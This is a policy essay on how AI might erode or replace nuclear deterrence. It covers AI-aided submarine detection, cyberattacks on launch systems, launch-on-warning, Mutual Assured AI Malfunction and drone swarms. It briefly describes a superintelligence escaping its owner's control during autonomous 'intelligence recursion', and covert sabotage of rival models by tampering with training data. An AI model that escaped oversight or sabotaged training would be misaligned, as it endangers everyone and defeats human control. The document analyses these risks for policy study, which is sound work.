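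Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in a 2026 interview with Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, that as AI gets better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, the premise that each side can strike back "disintegrates". He did not say how good the search would have to be. An attacker needs to find nearly everything at about the same time, then hit it all before it moves or fires. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes AI's potential very seriously but gives low odds that better detection alone would make this possible, because attackers might have to use scarce warheads on large stretches of ocean while defenders add cheap decoys. Some analysts go further and expect AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may work as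 a "fog of war machine".

### Delaying the order to retaliate

Wohlstetter's list of hurdles included getting a decision to retaliate through to the surviving weapons, and AI might raise that hurdle in several ways.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race to build AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, partly because it might undermine nuclear stability. They describe large numbers of fast autonomous weapons that could knock out command posts, and perhaps the nuclear weapons themselves, before defenders could react. Small drones could also do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, leaving the victim unsure whether a nuclear response was justified.

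Hackers might reach the same systems without firing anything. Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* observes that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit software flaws that people miss, and argues that they could penetrate nuclear targeting systems and the intelligence behind them. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds the possibility of attacks on the satellites that detect missile launches and of influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons. The weapons themselves are not networked, as the legal think tank LawAI points out, so the systems that carry launch orders are a likelier target.

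Governments have built backups for their leaders and their communications, so a permanent break is unlikely, but the attacker may not need one. Lalwani and her fellow researcher Sam Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive AI. Yet *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, ranks cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to block retaliation. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining launchers and submarines. A delay of an hour would also ease the hardest requirement of the search, which is that the attacker strike everything at once.

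### Absorbing a weakened reply

Missile defence has never looked capable of stopping a full attack by a large nuclear power. An interceptor must be close to a missile to hit it soon after launch, so a defender using space-based interceptors has to spread them around the whole planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and a faster missile many times that number. Further out in space, interceptors cannot easily tell warheads from decoys.

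After a successful first strike, missile defences would face far fewer warheads. For example, if a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of a state's 300 warheads, 30 would remain. If a cyberattack then delayed retaliation, and the attacker found and destroyed half of those, 15 would be left. A defence that stopped 80 per cent of incoming warheads would let three through, compared with 60 if the state had launched all 300.

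This combination is the most persuasive part of the technical case because none of the three methods has to be close to perfect. But it still leaves three warheads, and Waltz would have said that the prospect of losing three cities would deter anyone. With the other figures unchanged, the first strike would have to destroy about 97 per cent of the arsenal to bring the number of remaining warheads below one.

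### Why defenders might adapt too slowly

Defenders can respond to each of these methods, and in the past they had time to do so. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, each advance came slowly enough for the other side to diversify its forces.

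*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why that might change. Defence planning assumes that weapons development and scientific progress move at roughly the same pace. Weapons development is very slow. Work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade.

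Their evidence that scientific progress can suddenly accelerate comes partly from biology. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then took only a few years to reach an accuracy that, at the earlier rate, would not have been reached until the 2070s.

Pruet and colleagues apply the idea to submarines. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, then by 2040 the field would be where it would otherwise have been in about 2130. That is some fifty years after the Columbia class's planned service ends, yet in 2040 the last of its twelve boats would not have made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption. Jason Pruet helped write both papers, so they are not two independent judgements.

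Protein prediction is also a favourable example, because researchers had plenty of data and could check their answers easily. A network of undersea sensors would require construction as well as research. An attacker's missile defences would take time to build too. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years, which gives rivals time to build more warheads or sabotage the work. The timing argument is therefore strongest where an attacker needs mainly software, as in breaking into a command network or reanalysing data from existing sensors.

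The size of the attacker's lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state could easily open a decisive lead, because rivals can steal models or learn from their outputs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns, however, that AI that speeds up AI research could make a leader practically impossible to catch while rapid growth lasts. The blog post's author thinks the United States probably could not outpace China, which has its own AI industry and would keep repairing its deterrent. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and might make poorer use than China of the time its weapons give it.

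Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing forces will be enough, and suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, illustrates the trade-off. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that a weapon better able to get past American defences could stabilise deterrence by preserving Russia's ability to retaliate. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to protect it, other countries might think Russia was preparing to attack.

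### What leaders might do if they believed it

Much of the danger exists even if the technology does not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a state's mere impression that a rival can locate its weapons might undermine mutual assured destruction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Such fears are hard to settle because AI is harder to count than missiles.

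A government that feared its arsenal was vulnerable could enlarge it. To keep 50 warheads after an attack that destroys half its force, a government needs 100. If it thinks the attack would destroy 90 per cent, it needs 500, and its rival will see 500 warheads that could be used in a first strike.

A cheaper answer is to launch on warning, firing before the incoming warheads arrive. Suppose a leader considers losing the whole force as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching then looks better than waiting if the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds 1/(1 + π), where π is the leader's estimate of the chance that an attack would disarm the country. The leader has to be 91 per cent sure if π is 0.1, but only 53 per cent sure if π is 0.9. The formula overstates the case for launching, which does not save anyone from the warheads already on their way, but it shows how vulnerability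 makes a doubtful alarm more dangerous.

In his interview, Schmidt recalled the best-known doubtful alarm, from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction because a real first strike would have involved hundreds. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. If officers came to believe that AI could make a small or unfamiliar attack effective, they could no longer dismiss an alarm for not looking like a strike by hundreds of missiles.

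A state that fears losing its leaders may also be tempted to let subordinates or machines launch without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, for this purpose. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. In Schneider's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, recounted that the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that Britain and France followed. He added that Presidents Biden and Xi made a simpler joint statement in 2024. These promises limit the use of AI more clearly than they limit early launch or delegation to a junior officer.

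The most extreme response is to attack before the rival's advantage is fully developed. A state that expects to be disarmed later has a large W, the expected loss from waiting. Pruet and colleagues argue that the pace of AI progress matters. The weaker side has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but waiting may look worse than war if they arrive abruptly and decisively.

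Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival over its AI projects. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed country for running computers. Yet they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threatened state might also try to sabotage the rival's projects first.

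### Coercion without a war

A state that could disarm its rivals might never need to do so. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that a defender without retaliatory forces would be at the aggressor's mercy, and that both sides would know this before any attack.

Suppose a state wants a concession worth 50 and would lose 1,000 if its rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. If its first strike has a 0.1 chance of preventing retaliation, its expected loss from war is 900, so a threat to fight over the concession is an obvious bluff. If the chance is 0.99, the expected loss is 10 and the threat becomes believable. The weaker rival then does better to concede, which leaves the first state in a stronger position when it makes its next demand.

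*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower version that leaves the rival's arsenal untouched. The leading state builds overwhelming conventional forces and makes one demand at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war. For example, the United States might push for Taiwan's independence while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that they could not win a war over the island. Amodei similarly questions whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a swarm of conquering drones. This strategy is risky for the coercing state because nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. A leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

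Threatening a disarming strike is also a difficult way to coerce a rival, as is usually true of weapons that depend on surprise. The most convincing proof that the strike would work, such as publishing the positions of the rival's submarines, would show the rival what to fix. A vaguer threat would protect the secret, but the rival might respond by putting its missiles on launch on warning instead of giving way.

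## The case for deterrence based on AI itself

If AI could one day disarm a nuclear power, that country might protect itself by stopping its rivals from building such AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a deterrence regime based on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under this regime, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

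Schmidt has also claimed that huge forces of AI-guided drones would deter war because neither side could predict who would win. Unlike MAIM, which is aimed at AI projects that have not yet succeeded, this claim concerns weapons that armies already use. Neither is a plan for giving up nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want MAIM partly to keep nuclear deterrence working.

### Why rivals would fear success and failure alike

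In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that if a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, superhuman AI scientists would produce "superweapons", such as much better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They think speed would matter more than any one weapon, because the state could keep developing and fielding new ones faster than anyone else. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals; Russia, for example, would take little comfort from American promises.

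If the owner of a superintelligence loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including the owner's rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is more likely during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. Even the owner's allies would then have reason to worry. A rival government therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not anyone can control superintelligence.

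Recursion also explains why a small lead could matter so much. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) reports a speech in which Schmidt imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States. In most fields that would be close to a balance of power. But if progress became steep enough, the competitor might never catch up, and Schmidt said it would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. At those rates, a country that began its recursion six months early would complete five or sixty years' worth of research, respectively, before its rival started.

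### The ladder of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of steps that rivals could take as a project became more threatening:

1. espionage, to learn what the other state is building and where;
2. covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI performs poorly;
3. open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or power supply;
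4. physical attacks on data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A simple calculation shows why a state would start with covert sabotage. Suppose it would lose L if a rival obtained superintelligence, and thinks the rival's project has a chance q of succeeding. Sabotage that is sure to work is worthwhile if qL exceeds the state's expected loss from carrying it out, including the risk of provoking a war. If L is 1,000, covert sabotage with an expected loss of 10 is worthwhile once q passes 1 per cent, while an air strike with an expected loss of 300 is worthwhile only above 30 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a state that reasoned this way would interfere quietly with many projects and bomb very few.

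Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already do most of this. Training a leading AI model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would divert time and effort from the race.

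Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and deliveries, and were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was also a deliberate target, because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. This seems inconsistent with RUSI's account that debris damaged the site.

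The strikes show that a fairly simple weapon can disable a large commercial data centre. They are weaker evidence that a state would bomb one to stop an AI project, because Iran was already at war and the buildings it hit provided cloud services to businesses.

### Making the threat orderly

If states simply started sabotaging each other, one of them might attack too early or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and they propose several measures to reduce it.

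States would explain in advance which activities they consider intolerable and how they would escalate. The clearest redline is an intelligence recursion, in which huge numbers of AIs develop the next generation on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They accept some vagueness about other redlines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

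States would also build their data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. They would let rivals observe their projects, at first through ordinary spying and later by agreement. Possible tools include AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where AI chips are. Jaworek, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that Schmidt had earlier proposed a similar measure, a "no-surprise" treaty under which states would not test powerful systems in secret, since a rival might detect the test and react to it.

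The most counterintuitive measure is for states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well. A heavily fortified data centre might look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and rivals might attack before it was finished. In 1967, McNamara made much the same argument against a large missile defence.

### What MAIM copies from MAD and what it changes

The main feature MAIM shares with mutual assured destruction (MAD) is mutual vulnerability. Each side leaves something valuable exposed, and each has a reason to hold back as long as the other does. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM, like MAD, could begin without a treaty, though they think verification and enforcement would make it more stable.

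Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In traditional terms, it is mostly deterrence by denial, because a state that races for superintelligence expects to fail. The upper steps of the escalation ladder add some punishment.

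This difference affects how reliable the threat has to be. Let p be the chance that rivals stop a project, V the value of success and C the cost of the project. If a state that fails loses only what it spent, racing is worthwhile as long as (1−p)V exceeds C. With V at 1,000 and C at 50, rivals would need a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping the project to make racing not worthwhile. If failure also brought nuclear retaliation, with a further loss of 10,000, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough. MAD can therefore deter even when the threat is much less certain to work.

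Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on security, and it may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. If it continues anyway, its rivals at least learn how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat would be dependable enough even as a temporary measure.

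### Deterrence through unpredictable drone warfare

Schmidt explained the drone argument most fully in a May 2025 interview recorded in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*. He asked his interviewer to imagine that they were opponents, each with a million drones of varying capability. No human could plan an attack or a defence on that scale, so both sides would use reinforcement learning, in which an AI improves its plans through repeated trial and error. Each AI would plan attacks and defences at the same time. Schmidt thought the outcome would be so unpredictable that both sides would be too scared to fight, though he said this view "may be naive".

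He sounded more confident at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that algorithmic warfare "should be extremely self-deterring" because nobody can model what the algorithms will do. He contrasted this with the 1950s, when deterrence depended on counting the other side's weapons.

Schmidt has a stake in the subject because he has developed military drones for Ukraine through companies such as White Stork and Swift Beat, as Noema's *AI & Drones* notes. At the event that Jaworek describes, he had worried that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". His drone argument is better treated as a conjecture than as such a theory.

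The weakness of this argument is that an unpredictable war frightens only people who expect to lose it. Suppose the winner gains 100, the loser loses 100, and each side also loses infrastructure worth K. A government that puts its chance of winning at p expects 200p − 100 − K from fighting. If K is 30, war looks worthwhile when p is above 0.65. Two governments that can count each other's forces may agree that p is about 0.5, and then neither attacks. If nobody can model the algorithms, one government may convince itself that p is 0.7. If K is 100, however, no value of p makes war worthwhile. In this example, the loss of infrastructure deters war, but both governments have to be sure of that loss beforehand.

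Drones can destroy infrastructure. Noema reports that inexpensive drones did the most damage to the Gulf states' infrastructure in the recent war with Iran. Schmidt imagines a defence that stops 97 per cent of incoming drones and missiles. If 1,000 drones came in, 30 would get through. Those could sink a tanker or destroy an oil terminal, after which ships would change course and insurance and energy prices would rise. That would be very expensive, but far less destructive than McNamara's threat to destroy half of Soviet industry.

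Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of Schmidt's argument. Both sides have enormous numbers of drones and have seen what they do. In Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a transcript of a 2026 talk, Schmidt describes a largely frozen front where soldiers spend at least 50 days at a time in foxholes and die if they put their heads out. The armies have kept fighting anyway. This doesn't support Schmidt's argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because governments find it harder to end a war than to avoid starting one.

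His second argument is about denial. According to Goldman, he would defend a country with a layer of high-flying surveillance drones that find invaders and a layer of bomber drones that attack them, making invasion by land "essentially impossible". In the Milken interview he proposed something similar for Taiwan, with drone boats to stop a Chinese landing. This argument is easier to believe than the one about unpredictability, but it fits poorly with it, because an invader who is sure to fail can predict the outcome.

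### What the drones cost

Schmidt says a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank, a cost ratio of a thousand to one. For an American tank, which he prices at $30 million, the ratio is six thousand to one. These ratios assume that every drone hits. If only one in ten did, the ratio for the $5 million tank would still be a hundred to one in the attacker's favor.

The smallest drones are even cheaper. Schmidt mentions one that costs $500, and he said in 2025 that Ukraine aimed to build 10 million drones that year, most of them simple models. At $500 each, 10 million would cost $5 billion. The United Nations experts thought in 1969 that a one-megaton nuclear weapon required an investment of at least $5 billion, when a dollar was worth several times what it was in 2025.

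Defence against larger drones is expensive. Russia aims to make 1,000 Shaheds a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in a year. If the defender used one Patriot per drone, a year's production would last about 14 hours. Ukraine therefore uses cheaper defences where it can, including heavy machine guns and small drones that ram or chase the incoming ones.

As with Minuteman and Polaris, the price of the weapon is only part of the price of the deterrent. A $500 drone carries a small charge over a short distance, so it can threaten a neighbour's soldiers but not a great power's cities on another continent. A missile can also sit in a silo for decades, while a warehouse of drones might be obsolete within a year. Schmidt says successful companies in Ukraine reprogram their drones every day, and that the Russians adopt a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks. The owner would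 therefore have to pay for factories and programmers for as long as it wanted to deter anyone. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, likewise lists dependence on a strong industrial base as a weakness.

### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Schmidt mostly discusses drones that fight armies. Drones could also threaten civilians directly, which would make them more like nuclear weapons as a means of punishment. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unmanned weapons, examined this possibility for the US Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies and concluded that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction.

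The Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* defines a swarm as a group of drones that work together towards shared objectives. The swarm is fully autonomous if the drones move and choose targets by themselves. Such a swarm can exceed any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can keep adding drones, and it cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. START's summary of the same author's research, also titled *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, compares the potential harm to that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons.

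Some of the technology already exists. Choussat (2026) argues that drones can navigate inside buildings, follow people and deliver simple explosives, and that attacking civilians indiscriminately takes less autonomy than picking out hardened military targets. Swarm coordination is less mature. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, but The Cipher Brief describes Russia and Ukraine as still trying to develop swarms that make their own decisions.

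Kallenborn nonetheless thinks swarms would probably be a poor strategic deterrent and would be more useful for keeping an enemy out of an area or for assassination. One likely reason is that they are vulnerable to what he calls information countermeasures. A defender who jams or spoofs a swarm's communications may defeat thousands of drones at once, but would have to stop warheads one by one.

### Both proposals against the six tests

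Supporters of the two proposals claim to pass different tests, and they reject some of the tests altogether.

| Test | MAIM | Massed AI-guided drones |
|---|---|---|
| Assured damage | Claimed: AI projects are easy to disrupt | Claimed: some drones will always get through |
| Predictable damage | Claimed in part: clear steps, some deliberate ambiguity | Rejected: unpredictability is supposed to deter |
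| Survival | Claimed to matter less, since sabotage comes first | Little claimed for the force as a whole |
| Showing the force | Claimed for the steps and redlines | Possible for the drones, hardly for the algorithms |
| Believable threat | Claimed: rivals would be defending their survival | Claimed only through fear of the outcome |
| Identifying the sender and holding back | Identification rejected as unnecessary; restraint claimed | Not claimed |

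MAIM does not need a second-strike force, but the means of sabotage still have to survive. Spies lose their access, and companies repair the flaws that hackers planned to use. A project that is close to superintelligence may also have the best AI for finding spies and flaws. A state can show its rival a missile that could hit a data centre, but a hidden route into the rival's computers works only while it stays secret.

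Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reason for setting attribution aside. Sabotage sets back a training run whoever carries it out, so the prospect of it can discourage a race even if the saboteur stays anonymous. But they also want the early steps of the escalation ladder to serve as warnings, and a warning is of little use if the government it is meant for blames an accident or the wrong country.

The drones' biggest difficulties are survival and restraint. A drone force can lose individual drones, but it depends on the servers that plan for them. Schmidt told the Munich audience that such servers are legitimate targets and need protection. If one side could destroy the other's servers in a surprise attack, it would have an incentive to strike first.

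Jamming also makes restraint harder. A drone that loses its link to its operator is either useless or completes the attack by itself, and Schmidt expects every serious military to choose drones that can complete it. He also expects a side that requires human approval for each shot to face pressure to drop the requirement if its opponent has none. In the Milken interview, he relayed a Pentagon official's worry that so much weaponry overhead would be destabilising. A government with such a force could still decide when to launch it, but might be unable to call off an attack launched by mistake.

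## The case that nuclear deterrence will persist

One argument that nuclear deterrence will persist is that the alternatives are much weaker. Nuclear weapons pass all six tests for a deterrent, or come closer than anything else, and no proposed substitute passes more than a few. Another is that all nine nuclear-armed states are improving their arsenals, and several other states want their protection.

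### Why a substitute is hard to find

A missile submarine does well on every test except credibility, which is doubtful mainly when the threat is meant to protect an ally. The substitutes have more weak points. A state cannot reveal a secret pathogen, or a hidden route into a data centre, without weakening its own threat, and a drone force may depend on vulnerable servers. MAIM is a threat only to AI projects, so it would not deter an army from crossing a border. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to punish any attack that endangers it, whatever the attacker uses.

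Britain is putting up with ageing submarines and longer patrols to keep its nuclear deterrent. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes the country's "triple lock", a commitment to build four new missile submarines, keep at least one on patrol at all times, and make every upgrade the force needs. The new submarines are late, so the old ones must serve for 37 or 38 years. Patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s now reportedly last between 150 and 200, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. The government could ease the strain by letting patrols lapse for a few months, so its choice to continue them suggests that it still considers the deterrent necessary.

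### What the nine states have

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 54 fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which hold the warheads available for use, grew by 131.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Of which deployed, 2026 | Work under way |
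|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | New land-based missiles and submarines; nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | New land-based missile, submarine, bomber and sea-launched cruise missile |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | New silo fields, submarines and bomber |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | More warheads; new submarines and air-launched missile |
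| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | New submarines and warhead; higher ceiling on the stockpile |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | Longer-range missiles, some with several warheads |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | Sea-based weapons; missile with several warheads |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | Missile upgrades; undisclosed construction near Dimona |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | New intercontinental missiles; more fissile material |
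| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads has risen for nine years in a row.

The latest rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra warheads, and Kristensen and Korda, who compile SIPRI's figures, attribute Russia's increase partly to a reassessment based on new information. China, India and North Korea together added 40. The estimates are also uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer. The Federation of American Scientists' count (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) has the same world total, but the same two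 researchers lead both counts, so it is hardly a separate check.

China matters most for the future of nuclear deterrence. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) treats a Chinese stockpile of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 as possible, and notes that 1,000 would still be about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection of around 1,500 by 2035. To reach either number, China would have to add nearly 100 warheads a year, about five times what it added in 2025. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States, so it has room to deploy more warheads.

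Spending is rising as well. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). The United States spent $69.2 billion of that, about $12.4 billion more than the year before. Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals* reports that ICAN put China's spending at $13.5 billion, up 7 per cent, and that the world total was the highest since the group began tracking it in 2020. ICAN campaigns against these weapons, and its figures for secretive governments must be rough.

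Even a government with serious doubts about deterrence might pay for a nuclear arsenal. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost the United States $30 trillion, about a year of its national output. An arsenal costing $69.2 billion a year is then worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by 0.23 percentage points. Few officials would be confident that the reduction is smaller than that. But an arsenal can also cause a war, through a false alarm or a crisis that escalates, and if this adds 0.23 percentage points to the yearly chance of attack, it cancels the benefit.

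### After New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. As Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains, each side could also inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine disrupted the inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

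Vladimir Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

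A new treaty is difficult partly because governments disagree about which weapons and countries it should cover. Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage", and wanted China's growing arsenal included too. China refused to take part at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. By October the Kremlin was insisting that future talks also consider Britain and France, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Governments that thought nuclear weapons were losing their value would have little reason to bargain this hard over them.

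Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons. Their statement repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date and made no commitment to cut arsenals, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports. The 1985 statement also brought no immediate cuts, but large reductions followed within six years.

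The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they have room for and both countries hold spare warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that each country planned its modernisation on the assumption that the other would stay within New START's limits. Without that assurance, planners will probably prepare for the worst. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* argues that an American build-up would be pointless, because the existing force is largely invulnerable and more than enough to deter any nuclear attack.

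### What growing arsenals are evidence of

Growing nuclear arsenals are strong evidence that states are not replacing nuclear deterrence, since a state that had found a better threat would not need more nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence that nuclear deterrence is not eroding, because a government that feared for its second-strike capability would also expand and upgrade its forces.

That fear seems to lie behind some of the current programmes. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason states modernise may be to keep a secure second strike as adversaries' offensive and defensive weapons improve. China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles. It may now keep a few mounted, and it is developing an early-warning system, apparently so that it could retaliate more reliably. Russia has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and North Korea is building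 missiles that can manoeuvre around defences. The worry behind these programmes is mostly about accurate missiles and missile defence, which were improving well before AI became central to the argument.

The recent shift in American policy would be surprising if nuclear deterrence were eroding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would give more weight to tactical nuclear weapons and, according to NBC News, less to "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear forces on the ground, intercepting them in flight or disabling them by other means. A government that expected AI to make a disarming strike feasible would have good reason to keep the damage limitation requirement. Elbridge Colby, who is in charge of Pentagon policy, said that because the United States and China both have nuclear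 weapons, neither will be able to dominate absolutely.

The review may not survive, since it has already alarmed some members of Congress and their staff who want a larger force. The administration is also planning Golden Dome, a damage-limiting missile shield with an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A government could also drop the requirement because China's growing arsenal has made it too expensive, without having formed any view about AI.

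### Habit and procurement

Budgets may show only that large programmes are hard to stop. The American Sentinel missile, Minuteman III's planned replacement, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost estimate. Before approving it, officials dismissed alternatives that seemed workable and potentially far cheaper. Because of the delay, Minuteman III will now serve until at least 2050 rather than the mid-2030s, so the original deadline looks less urgent. Kristensen and Korda include corporate lobbying and media hype among the causes of modernisation.

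Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much a government values its weapons. If a missile costs 81 per cent more than planned, the budget rises but the country gets nothing extra. Delays can also raise spending by forcing a government to pay for the old and new systems at the same time, as the US Navy may have to do with its submarines. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. Russia may be continuing the programme as much for prestige as for strategy.

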